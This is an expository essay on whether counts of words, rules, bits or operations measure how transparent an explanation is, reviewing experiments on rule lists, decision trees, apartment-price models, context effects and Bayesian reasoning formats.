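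Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in general, so anyone who wants a number has to measure an explanation's length in some particular code. In one simple code, each of the two shops' trees takes 24 bits: seven for its shape (one for each question or outcome, to show which it is), nine to pick three questions from a list of eight, and eight to assign the four outcomes, at two bits each. This count therefore can't distinguish two policies that a customer would experience quite differently.

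Description length also doesn't count the work a reader must do to unpack a short description. A computer can recover all million digits of π from the short program, but a person who reads the program still doesn't know the last one. Some versions of the measure add a term for the time that unpacking takes.

### Surprisal

Words in an explanation vary in how predictable they are. The surprisal of a word is the number of bits it carries, given the words before it:

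surprisal = −log₂ p(word | earlier words)

If a reader thinks that "pressure" has a 90% chance of following "the patient has high blood", that word carries about 0.15 bits for her. If she gives "sugar" a one in sixteen chance, it carries 4 bits. This number of bits is the word's surprisal, and adding up the surprisal of every word gives a total for the text. In practice the probabilities come from a language model, a program trained to predict words, so the total measures the burden on a reader whose expectations match the model's. A single model can't match both a cardiologist and her patient, because they have different expectations.

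Saxon, Levy and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions*, turned this difference between readers into a measure of style. They took GPT-2, a language model trained on general text from the web, and trained a second copy on 100,000 papers, mostly from computer science. For each description of a software system, they calculated

C = (total surprisal for the academic model) − (total surprisal for the general model)

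A high score means the text is closer to general writing than to academic writing. The formula adds up the differences without dividing by the number of words, so a long text can get a more extreme score than a short one in the same style.

Saxon and colleagues also wanted to measure how much a short description discloses about a system. They reasoned that if an abstract contains a lot of information about a paper, a program should be able to reconstruct much of the paper from it. So they had GPT-2 write a version of the paper from the abstract, and calculated how much of the real paper this version recovered, measured in three-word sequences. Rare sequences counted for more because they carry more bits. For a second score, they skipped the writing step and compared each sentence of the paper with the most similar sentence in the abstract.

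Saxon and colleagues tested the three scores on 55 abstracts describing systems meant for the general public, such as translation tools and news readers. Four doctoral students rated how well each abstract explained the system's task, its workings and its use of data. The style score correlated with the ratings for task at 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, and barely correlated with the other two. Recovery of three-word sequences correlated with the ratings for workings at 0.31 and with those for data at 0.28. They consider the scores a valid proxy for opinions. That seems generous, since a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings. With nine comparisons on 55 abstracts, one or two of the weaker results could also be due to chance.

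The recovery scores measure how much of a long document a short one implies, which is closer to completeness than to transparency. This is useful to know about a privacy notice, but a notice can imply a lot and still confuse its readers. Completeness and transparency may also conflict, since abstracts that did well on the sentence comparison tended to have a more academic style (a correlation of −0.33), although the other recovery score showed no such pattern.

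Ten online workers also read each abstract. They were more likely to say they understood the system when the style was less academic (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38), but they did no better on questions about what they had read. They spent an average of 35 seconds on the whole survey, which at Brysbaert's average reading speed is enough to read about 140 words, with no time left to answer questions. Many may have skimmed, so the result is weak evidence about whether plainer style helps people remember what they read.

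### Understanding as compression

The limits of memory and time are one reason to count the information in an explanation, but philosophers have suggested a deeper one. In 2019, Daniel Wilkenfeld argued that understanding is closely related to compression. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses his idea to describe how researchers explain the inner workings of neural networks. On this view, people understand a series of observations if they have a shorter explanation that lets them reproduce the observations or predict more of them. A purely random series has no shorter explanation, so it can't be understood.

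An ideal pendulum is one example. Recording its position once a second for an hour produces 3,600 numbers. One equation and the starting conditions can replace them all and also give the pendulum's position in the next hour. Someone who knows the equation seems to understand the pendulum in a way that someone with only the list does not.

This argument supports comparing an explanation's length with the length of what it explains, rather than simply preferring short explanations. The first shop's tree takes 24 bits in the simple code above. Recording what each of 10,000 customers received would take about 17,500 bits even in the most efficient code, at 1.75 bits each. Anyone who has the tree and the customers' answers to the three questions can work out all 10,000 results. The note "this customer got a refund" is shorter than the tree but explains almost nothing. Counts of rules, words or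 bytes don't make this comparison because they measure only the explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that compression is not enough. A zip file is smaller than the original document and contains the same information, but it doesn't obviously give anyone a better understanding. They conclude that explanations are the kind of compression that helps people understand. That may well be true, but it can't serve as a measure, since an analyst would need to know which compressions help people understand before she could start counting.

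A stricter reading of the account might avoid the circularity. If people understand something only when they can reproduce the data themselves, the zip file doesn't provide understanding, because a computer has to unpack it. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* uses a similar idea to compare an image-recognition network with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to choose moves. A person could study the search method for an hour and then use it to play a game with pen and paper, but an hour studying the network's internal numbers would not enable her to classify pictures. A commenter suggested that the real difference is compressibility, but added that a short version of something may exist and still be too hard for anyone to find.

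On the stricter reading, what the reader retains must be short, and the length of the text is only indirect evidence of that. The pendulum equation fits on one line, but a reader who doesn't know what a cosine is can't use it to calculate the pendulum's position. She might need five pages of explanation before she could use it, and those pages would make every count in this section worse.

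## Does a smaller explanation lead to better understanding?

Many programs that generate explanations keep them short, on the assumption that shorter ones are easier to follow. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) repeats a complaint made in 2000 by Michael Pazzani, a machine-learning researcher, that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Since then, several groups have given people explanations of different sizes and recorded how long they took, how many questions they got right, and how difficult or convincing they found the explanation. These measures can disagree, because a reader may find a short explanation easy but answer incorrectly, or spend twice as long on a longer one and answer correctly.

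### Categories and their shortest formulas

Some evidence that length matters comes from experiments on how people learn categories. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins used eight objects, each large or small, black or white, and one of two shapes, such as a triangle or a square. People learned by trial and error which four of the eight belonged to a category. They quickly learned categories like "the black ones", while "black triangles and white squares" took longer. In the hardest category, changing any single property of an object, such as its colour, moved it into or out of the category.

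Jacob Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), proposed that how hard a category is to learn depends on the length of its shortest logical formula, measured by the number of times it mentions a property. "Black" has one mention, "black and triangular, or white and square" has four, and the hardest category has ten. Feldman taught people many more categories and found that they did worse on those with longer formulas. Lage, Chen and colleagues, in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), took his result as a reason to expect people to need more time for rules with a more complicated logical structure.

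Critics, including Ronaldo Vigo in 2006, pointed out that some of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest possible. Feldman had counted six mentions for categories such as "small and black, or large and triangular", which needs only four. "Black and triangular, or white and square" also needs four, yet people in the 1961 experiment found the first kind harder.

A formula's length also depends on which connecting words it may use. Feldman allowed "and", "or" and "not". If "either one or the other, but not both" is also allowed, the formula for the hardest category needs only three mentions, making it shorter than the formulas for some categories that people learn more easily.

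Feldman's participants also had to discover each category from examples rather than read a formula for it, and discovering a rule may be hard in ways that reading one isn't.

### Seconds per line

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed participants a list of rules about an alien's tastes, some facts about the alien's situation and a recommended meal. With the rules still in front of them, participants decided whether the meal fitted. One rule might define "windy" as coughing or checking the news, and another might call for fruit and grains on windy weekends. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could rely on what they already knew about food. A second version of the experiments used the same logic with symptoms and drugs.

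The researchers recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and analysed the answers of 452. Nearly all of the other 148 were excluded because they had failed the practice questions. Different participants saw lists that varied in the number of lines, the number of foods or drugs in each line, the number of newly defined concepts, or how often the relevant facts came up.

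Lage and colleagues, who included most of the same researchers, ran similar experiments in 2019. They recruited 900 people and kept 367 of them. They also added two tasks. In one, participants chose a suitable meal or drug themselves. In the other, they worked out whether changing one fact would change the verdict on a recommendation.

The table gives the estimated number of seconds that each addition cost a reader who answered correctly.

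| Addition | 2018, recipes | 2018, medicine | 2019, recipes | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more food or drug type per line | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repeat of the relevant facts | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Every addition slowed readers down, although several of the smaller figures could be due to chance, including both 2019 figures for repeats. New concepts added the most time in all four columns. Lage and colleagues note that designers of such rule sets have often tried to reduce overlap between rules, which is much the same as reducing repeats. They suggest that designers pay more attention to length and new concepts.

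Each extra line added about three times as much time in the 2018 study as in the 2019 study, even though the materials were very similar. For recipes, going from two lines to ten would add about 30 seconds by the 2018 estimate and about 8 by the 2019 estimate. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since the 2018 participants only checked recommendations. Whatever the reason, multiplying the number of lines in an explanation by a fixed number of seconds won't give a reliable reading time.

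Both groups also compared two ways of presenting a concept. A list could either define "windy" on its own line and then use the word, or write out "coughing or checking the news" wherever it was needed. Readers took between 8 and 15 seconds longer with the definition, perhaps because they had to find another line and then come back. The researchers had expected the definition to save time.

This counts against the idea that a named concept reduces the reader's mental load by grouping several items into one. But the names had little chance to help, because each defined concept appeared only twice in the rules, according to *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the longer report on the same experiments. Learning a definition is more useful when the term recurs often, as in a tax guide that uses "small business" thirty times. Familiar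 names may also work better than arbitrary ones. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ute Schmid and others in which recognisable concepts sometimes made a program's rules quicker to apply.

The reader's task often mattered more than the size of the list. In the 2019 experiments on size, answering a "what if" question about a changed fact took 14 to 21 seconds longer than choosing a meal or drug. Lengthening the list from two lines to ten added only 8 to 9 seconds, according to the estimates in the table.

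Participants in the 2019 experiments also rated how hard each list was to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). The ratings mostly rose with response time. Each extra line raised the rating by 0.05 and each new concept by about 0.2, while the "what if" question raised it by about one point in the experiments on size. Lage and colleagues warn that workers on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so they may have disliked anything that slowed them down. Readers with no financial reason to hurry might not mind a longer list as much.

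### Slower readers and wrong answers

An explanation's size had much less effect on whether people answered correctly. In the 2019 experiments, none of the changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. In the medical version of the 2018 experiments, accuracy fell slightly with each extra line but rose slightly with each new concept. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of difficulty may make people think more slowly and carefully.

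Two features of the experiments probably hid some of the effect. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people who found a list difficult could take longer and still answer correctly. They also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which in 2019 was more than half of the recruits. Those people are the most likely to find a list of logical rules opaque, and a real explanation would have to make sense to some of them.

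Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, excluded far fewer people, keeping 930 of the 1,000 they recruited through the survey website Prolific. Those 930 had passed a simple addition question and said they had tried their best. Each participant worked with three models: a decision tree, a logistic regression (which multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold) and a small neural network, which needs several rounds of such sums. For each model, participants first worked out a yes-or-no answer for one case by hand. They then said what the answer would be after a small change to the case, without space to repeat the calculation.

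| Model | Right on the first case | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Someone who guessed would get each question right half the time. If everyone who couldn't follow the decision tree had guessed, a score of 77% would mean that only about 54% of people could follow it. The same calculation gives about 7% for the neural network after the change, and its score was too close to guessing for the researchers to conclude that anyone understood it.

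Slack and colleagues measured size by counting the operations a computer performs to reach an answer, as an estimate of the reader's work. In a decision tree, each question counts as three operations: looking up a fact, checking whether the path has ended, and choosing a branch. In their example tree, a case that passed through five questions took 17 operations, and one that passed through ten took 32. This count depends on the case as well as the explanation, as does the average path length for the shops' trees.

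Participants took longer as the number of operations increased, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. The paper's abstract reports that accuracy also decreased, but the results show a clear trend only within decision trees. The other two kinds of model showed no clear pattern, perhaps because their operation counts varied less or because some participants never understood the task.

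Participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which had more than 100 operations. Slack and colleagues suggest that 100 operations might be near the limit of what people can follow. But no tree or regression in the study was that large, so the difficulty could have come from the number of operations or from the kind of calculation.

### Two features or eight

People who use a model more often want to know whether to follow its advice than to carry out its calculations by hand. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied this in four experiments in which 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model.

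One version of the model used only two features. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Another used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments and the same rounded predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

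The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others had to guess their model's prediction before they saw it, which tests simulatability. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best. People who saw all eight weights guessed worst, behind even those who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but the second experiment, with 750 people and lower apartment prices, gave the same result. Perhaps eight sums were too many to do in one's head, while people who saw no weights could rely on the ten practice apartments.

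Understanding the model better did not make people follow it more closely. The researchers measured how closely people followed the model by |m − u|, the distance between the model's prediction of an apartment's price, m, and the person's final estimate, u. On ordinary apartments, this distance was about the same for people who saw the two-feature model's weights as for people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. Following the model more closely would have improved people's estimates, because the model was more accurate on average than the people who adjusted its predictions.

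The experiment ended with two unusual apartments that the model overpriced. One had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted a price of about $1.5 million. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its price than people who didn't, even though seeing the weights should have helped them notice the mistake. The other apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. People with no model estimated this apartment's price more accurately than people who had one.

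Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In their third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again did worse on the unusual apartments, but with it there was no significant difference.

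These results suggest that even a short explanation can do harm. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, which fits in one sentence and is small by any of the counts described earlier, yet the model still drew people's attention away from an obviously strange apartment. The number of features mattered a great deal when people had to predict what the model would do, but in the first experiment it made no clear difference to whether they corrected the price of the apartment with three bathrooms.

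Participants' confidence was also a poor guide. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's weights rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output. They did not follow the model's predictions any more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

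### When readers do better with more

A longer explanation can also help by including something the reader needs. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), a qualitative study of people using a song recommender, Todd Kulesza and colleagues varied the completeness of the program's explanations and their soundness, which is close to faithfulness. According to Narayanan and colleagues' summary of the study, completeness was important for people to form an accurate picture of how the program worked. Kulesza and colleagues also reported that explanations with very low soundness took more mental effort and reduced people's trust, so simplifying an explanation can make it harder to use.

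Such a study can't show how much information is enough. More detail may also cause problems that a test of understanding doesn't detect. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Adrian Bussone and others on systems that help doctors make decisions. In that study, overly detailed explanations increased trust but led users to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, avoided this over-reliance but reduced trust.

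Longer explanations can also be more convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about how plausible they found rules in four subject areas. People showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the areas they preferred longer ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed claim to be more probable than one part of it. For example, "the shop closed because its rent went up and its owner fell ill" might seem more likely than "the shop closed because its rent went up." The longer claim makes a better story, but it can't be more probable, because it requires the shorter one to be true.

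The people in this study judged plausibility, so their answers don't show that longer rules are easier to understand. Some of them found longer rules more believable, whereas the readers of the alien rules found longer lists harder to use. People's opinion of an explanation can therefore improve or worsen with its length, depending on what they are asked. Researchers who simply ask which explanation is "better" could confuse believability with ease of use.

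### Removing detail and grouping it

In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) compared two ways of simplifying explanations from a program that reasons from explicit rules. One is to remove details that make no difference in the cases at hand. If every flower in a collection has spiky leaves, the leaves can't help distinguish the flowers that have a scent. The other is to group details that lead to the same result. If flowers that grow in water and flowers that grow in mud both count as needing water, the explanation can group them as "water or mud".

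Participants learned to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations, then classified six new ones without explanations. One group got full explanations, one got explanations with details removed, one got explanations with details grouped, and one got explanations with both simplifications. The paper gives a final sample of 99, but its four groups add up to 97. The groups were very uneven: 44 people got both simplifications and only 15 got removal alone.

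People who got grouped explanations classified the new examples more accurately than people who got full ones, whether or not the researchers had also removed details. Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy. The overall difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.049, against the usual threshold of 0.05), so the result needs repeating with more people.

In Saribatur and colleagues' study, the group whose explanations combined removing details with grouping answered faster than the groups that got full explanations or only grouping. The paper reports no significant gain in speed for removal alone, but with 15 people in that group, it could easily have missed one. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that removing details is what makes people faster.

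The simplifications did not significantly change how confident people were in their answers. People in the four groups also found the explanations about equally useful, even though some had learned more from them.

Grouping may have helped because it added information. A reader who sees "water or mud" in the explanation of one flower knows that a flower in mud would also qualify, without having to work that out from "water" alone. If so, the grouped explanation is better because it covers more of the new cases, and anyone judging it by word count would miss the improvement or even count it as a loss.

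### From alien recipes to bank letters

Across these experiments, an explanation's size predicted how long readers took better than it predicted any other outcome. More lines, more new concepts and more operations all made people slower. Size also predicted how well people could work out a model's answer by hand when the differences in size were large, such as two weights versus eight, or a short path through a tree versus a long one. It did not predict well how accurate careful readers were when they had unlimited time, or whether people noticed a mistake.

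Most of the tasks were artificial, and the alien experiments make short explanations look better than they would in ordinary reading, because every list of rules, long or short, contained everything the reader needed to answer the question. When a bank shortens a letter, it usually has to leave something out, and the missing part may be what the customer wanted to know.

Other features of the experiments probably make length look less harmful than it is. The participants earned money for finishing, so they kept going when an explanation was tedious. Some spent half an hour on a neural network, but few customers would spend that long on a letter. If a customer stops after five minutes, an explanation that only took longer to understand in the laboratory will leave her understanding less. The lists in the alien experiments also had no more than about ten lines, so they don't show how readers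 would cope with fifty pages.

The invented subjects removed the effects of prior knowledge, which made the comparisons fair but left out much of what makes real explanations easy or hard. A nurse reading about drugs she gives every day would probably need less time than a Mechanical Turk worker reading about imaginary ones, even if the rules had the same form. Lage and colleagues found similar trends in their recipe and medical versions, but both were about aliens, so the similarity is little evidence of how the results would change for experts.

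Computer code offers a more realistic test, because programmers read it for a living and researchers have many ways to count what is in it. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino et al., 2021) compared 121 measures of code, its documentation and its developers with 444 evaluations of how well 63 developers had understood pieces of code. No single measure captured understanding. Combinations did somewhat better, but not well enough for practical use.

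This result is fairly easy to reconcile with the alien experiments, in which Narayanan, Lage and their colleagues changed one feature of a list at a time and kept the others as constant as they could. Pieces of real code differ in purpose, naming, style and familiarity at once, and these differences can easily outweigh the effect of length. A count may therefore be useful for comparing two versions of the same explanation but nearly useless for ranking explanations of different things. Even among decision trees, the best count may vary. Slack and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used people's responses to choose which measure a program should minimise, such as the number of questions or the average path, and the choice depended on the data set.

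CK's choice between six factors and twenty is closer to a comparison of two versions. If each extra factor added as much time for her as an extra line did for readers of the alien rules, the longer letter would take her 14 to 53 seconds longer. Those rates may not apply to a letter about credit, and exact cut-offs could take longer to read than a simple rule. But even several times that much extra time would matter little to someone who wants to contest a refusal, so reading time alone is a weak reason to give her the shorter letter.

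## Why are measures of volume said to be too weak?

Anyone who scores an explanation's transparency by counting its words, rules or bits assumes that the less there is to process, the more transparent the explanation is. Let V(E) be the volume of an explanation E. On this assumption, an explanation with a lower V is always more transparent, and two explanations with the same V are equally transparent. Someone who only needs to decide whether an explanation is transparent enough can choose a limit v and accept every explanation with V(E) ≤ v.

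Measures of volume are usually said to be too weak because they count some short explanations as transparent even though nobody understands them. A definition is too weak when it includes things that don't belong. For example, defining a bird as "an animal that flies" is too weak because it includes bats. Volume measures also have the opposite fault. They exclude some long explanations that readers understand well, just as the bird definition excludes penguins. One clear case of either kind refutes volume as a definition of transparency, though a measure can be wrong about a few odd cases and still be useful.

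### Two terms for 256 layers

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, would like tools that translate a neural network into pseudocode, an informal outline of a program that people can read. He wants the pseudocode to be faithful, so that anyone who replaces each term with its full definition gets back the original network or something very close to it. He also wants the terms to be understandable, and he uses an image-recognition network with 256 layers to show why faithfulness is not enough. A correct description of this network is

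output = f2(f1(input))

where f1 is whatever the first 128 layers do and f2 is whatever the other 128 do. The description has only two terms, but it gives no idea how the network recognises a dog. Filan would prefer one in which the network detects edges, uses them to find floppy ears, spheres and textures, and combines these to judge what the picture shows. That description would be longer and far more useful.

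Researchers who split a network's internal numbers into separate components have to guard against the same trick. In episode 41 of Filan's podcast AXRP (2025), Lee Sharkey explains that the components should add up to the original network, and that the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. A single component that contained the whole network would pass both tests, so he also wants each component to be simple.

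A defender of volume measures could object that the two-term description is short only because most of it is missing. If the definitions of f1 and f2 are part of the explanation, it contains every number in 256 layers, and a volume measure correctly gives it a very poor score. If they are not, the explanation is only that the network does one thing and then another. Anyone can understand that, so the explanation is transparent but very incomplete, much like the credit agency's statement to CK that it had given equal weight to certain data about her.

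This objection is sound, but it doesn't justify the counts people use in practice. A program that counts terms or features doesn't check whether the reader knows what they stand for, so it would give f2(f1(input)) a score of two.

### Clear modules in a tangled whole

Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work on cryptography, doubted that Filan's plan would succeed even if the terms were as clear as possible. He guessed that if someone trained a network to be as capable as a person and then translated it into pseudocode, the pseudocode would have so many modules and interactions that no team of people could understand it. He compared the result to spaghetti code, software whose parts are hopelessly entangled. Dai had met a mild form of the problem himself when he rewrote some data-compression software because he couldn't find the cause of a bug. He hoped the new version was easier to understand,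 but it was significantly slower.

Some of the counts described earlier, such as the average number of conditions per rule, measure the parts of an explanation separately. An explanation made of a thousand clear modules would score well on them, however the modules interacted. Counting the modules as well would account for the explanation's size, but not for the interactions.

Suppose an insurance company has two offices, each with twenty clerks who process every application together. In the first, each clerk fills in one box on a form, using only the previous box, and passes the form on. In the second, all twenty clerks can read and change a single shared figure at any time. The manual for either office might need only one line per clerk. To predict what a clerk in the first office will write, a reader needs to know only what the previous clerk wrote. In the second office, any of the 190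 pairs of clerks might affect each other, and the result can depend on who acted first.

People often understand things they can't take in all at once, which weakens Dai's argument. Nobody thinks about every part of a laptop together, but engineers can explain it one level at a time, from the programs down to the transistors. This works because the levels affect each other in limited ways, so someone designing a spreadsheet can ignore individual transistors. Whether large trained networks have such levels is an empirical question, and Dai offered a guess rather than evidence.

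### The same words in a different order

Experiments that give people the same text under different conditions are harder to dismiss. In 1972, the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played 52 people a recording of a passage about a procedure in which "you arrange things into different groups depending on their makeup". The passage also says that it is better to do too few things at once than too many, and that a mistake can be expensive. It never mentions that the procedure is washing clothes.

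According to InThinking's *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, a summary for psychology students, one group learned the topic from a ten-word sentence in their instructions before they heard the passage. Another group learned it afterwards, and a third never did. Everyone rated how well they had understood the passage and then had five minutes to write down what they could remember. Two judges scored the answers against a list of 18 ideas the researchers had drawn up beforehand.

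| Group | People | Average comprehension rating (1 to 7) | Average ideas recalled (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never told the topic | 17 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Told afterwards | 17 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Told beforehand | 18 | 4.5 | 5.8 |

Adding ten words before a passage of about 160 words roughly doubled both scores, but adding a similar sentence afterwards did not help. The comparison between the groups told beforehand and afterwards is more damaging to volume measures. Both groups received almost the same words, so no count of words, ideas or rules could explain why one remembered twice as much as the other.

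Another of their experiments used a passage about what might go wrong if some balloons popped or a wire broke. The passage makes sense only to someone who has seen a picture of a man serenading a woman at a high window, with balloons holding up his loudspeaker. According to lecture slides from Simon Fraser University, people who saw the picture first recalled an average of 8.0 ideas out of 14, while people who saw it afterwards, or not at all, recalled 3.6.

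Nail IB's *The Power of Context in Text Comprehension*, a set of student notes, gives the scores of two more groups in the experiment. People who heard the passage twice without the picture recalled only 3.8 ideas, so doubling their listening time hardly helped. Others first saw a picture of the same objects in the wrong arrangement, and they recalled 4.0. Counting the objects would give the same result for both pictures, but only the picture that showed how the objects were related helped much.

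*The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Memory*, a research review, concludes from these experiments that knowledge helps people understand and remember new information if that knowledge is both available and accessible. Presumably everyone who heard the laundry passage knew how to wash clothes, but most could not use that knowledge until they knew what the passage was about.

The experiments are limited as evidence about explanations. The researchers made the passages baffling by hiding their subject, which few people do on purpose when they explain something. Participants heard the passages on a recording, so unlike readers, they couldn't go back once they knew the topic. They were tested on memory, which isn't the same as understanding, although their comprehension ratings followed the same pattern.

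Less extreme versions of the problem are common, however. *Lookbacks During Studying*, a report on how students reread textbooks, argues that a principle f(A), which uses a definition A, will be difficult or impossible to understand unless the reader already understands A and still remembers it. A textbook is the same length whether it defines "momentum" a page before first using the word or a page after. Order can matter in ordinary prose too. *Human processing of knowledge from texts*, by Thorndyke and Hayes-Roth, reports that people remembered more of a news story after an editor had shortened it, but also after an editor had only rearranged it.

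### The same information in a different form

A diagram and a paragraph can hold the same information but take very different amounts of work to use. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in either one from the other. They are also computationally equivalent if any inference that is quick and easy to draw from one is quick and easy to draw from the other.

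Larkin and Simon's main example is a physics problem in which two weights hang from a system of ropes and three pulleys, and the solver must find the ratio of the weights that keeps everything still. They translated the problem into a list of 25 elements, such as "weight 1 hangs from rope p", and worked out how much of the list a simple program would have to search at each step. To conclude that rope p carries the whole of the first weight, the program must check that no other rope supports it, which means going through all 25 elements. The program takes seven steps and checks 138 elements, counting repeats, to find that the second weight must be five times the first.

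They then gave every element a location, as in a diagram, and let the program read everything at a location at once. The program could now move from each rope to the pulley it touched, and it needed the same seven steps but almost no searching. In the diagram, a solver can see at a glance that only one rope holds up the first weight.

No people took part in this comparison, and the figure of 138 depends on assumptions about how a reader searches a list. A person who read the problem in words would probably draw a diagram straight away, as everyone Larkin and Simon had observed did. But their argument applies to Kolmogorov complexity, the most abstract volume measure, as well as to simple counts. If a program can translate the list into the diagram and back, the shortest descriptions of the two differ by no more than about the length of that program. The measure therefore gives them similar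 values, even if the diagram saves the reader nearly all the searching.

Larkin and Simon also insist that a representation is useful only to people with the skills to use it. Physics professors complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, but diagrams are largely useless to students who have never learned to reason from them. Similarly, people who read Russian in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman letters will struggle to read Russian in Roman letters, although they know the language and both alphabets.

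Larkin and Simon relied on a computer model, but research on how people understand medical tests has produced a similar result with human participants. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, used a problem about breast cancer screening. One woman in a hundred has the disease, the test detects 80% of cases, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. A woman tests positive, and the question is how likely she is to have cancer. The answer comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

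(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The probability is just under 8%, but in an earlier study 95 out of 100 physicians had put it between 70% and 80%.

The same facts are easier to use when stated as numbers of women. Out of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the other 990, 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again about 0.078.

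Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compared four ways to state such problems, giving the numbers as either probabilities or frequencies and using either the three standard facts or a shorter set of two. In the short probability version, readers are told only that 10.3% of women test positive and that 0.8% both test positive and have cancer. The table below counts the words that state the facts in the breast cancer problem. Its last column gives the share of answers that followed Bayes' theorem when 60 students tried fifteen such problems.

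| Version | Facts | Words | Answers that followed Bayes' theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, standard | 3 | 54 | 16% |
| Probabilities, short | 2 | 40 | 28% |
| Frequencies, standard | 3 | 45 | 46% |
| Frequencies, short | 2 | 37 | 50% |

The second and third rows contradict a volume measure. The short probability version has fewer facts and words than the standard frequency version, but the students did much worse with it. Counting calculations also gives the wrong order, because the short probability version needs only a division, 0.8/10.3, while the standard frequency version needs an addition as well, 8/(8 + 95).

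Professionals also benefit from frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46% of physicians reached the right answer when they saw frequencies, compared with about 10% when they saw probabilities. The size of the benefit varies, though. *Frequency Phobia and Probability Blindness* (Weber et al., 2018) discusses a 2017 meta-analysis in which the success rate was 24% with frequencies and 4% with probabilities, so about three quarters of people still failed with frequencies.

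Psychologists disagree about why frequencies help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suggest that human minds evolved to learn from counts of events, long before anyone invented percentages. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* examines other possible causes, including the number of steps in the solution and how well the question matches the data. The frequency versions also asked a slightly different question: how many women in a group had cancer, rather than how likely one woman was to have it. On any of these explanations, the students' success depends on something that a word count doesn't measure.

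### When a longer text is clearer

Volume measures also have the opposite fault of ruling out explanations that readers understand well. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996), Danielle McNamara and colleagues gave students different versions of a text about heart disease. For the fullest version, the researchers had added headings, linking words and short explanations, and replaced vague pronouns with the nouns they stood for. These changes made the text longer, but they also made explicit the connections that readers of the sparser versions had to work out themselves.

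Students who knew little about the subject understood the fuller text better. Students who already knew a lot also remembered more of the fuller text, but they did better with the sparsest version on questions that required inference or problem solving. The best text therefore depended on both the reader and the task. Choosing the text with the fewest words would have given everyone the sparsest version, including the beginners who most needed the additions.

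McNamara and colleagues thought that gaps in the text made knowledgeable students think harder, because they had to supply the missing connections themselves. If so, the sparse version was better for these students because it was harder to read. That is awkward for any theory in which readers understand a text when it takes little effort. It also complicates the definition of transparency, since some readers might learn less from an explanation that is easy to take in than from one that takes work.

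The expertise reversal effect, in which help for beginners hinders experts, shows a similar pattern but may have a different cause. Slava Kalyuga, an educational psychologist, and his colleagues Paul Chandler and John Sweller studied trainee electricians. Inexperienced trainees learned more from a circuit diagram with explanatory text on it than from the diagram alone. As the trainees gained experience, they began to do better without the text.

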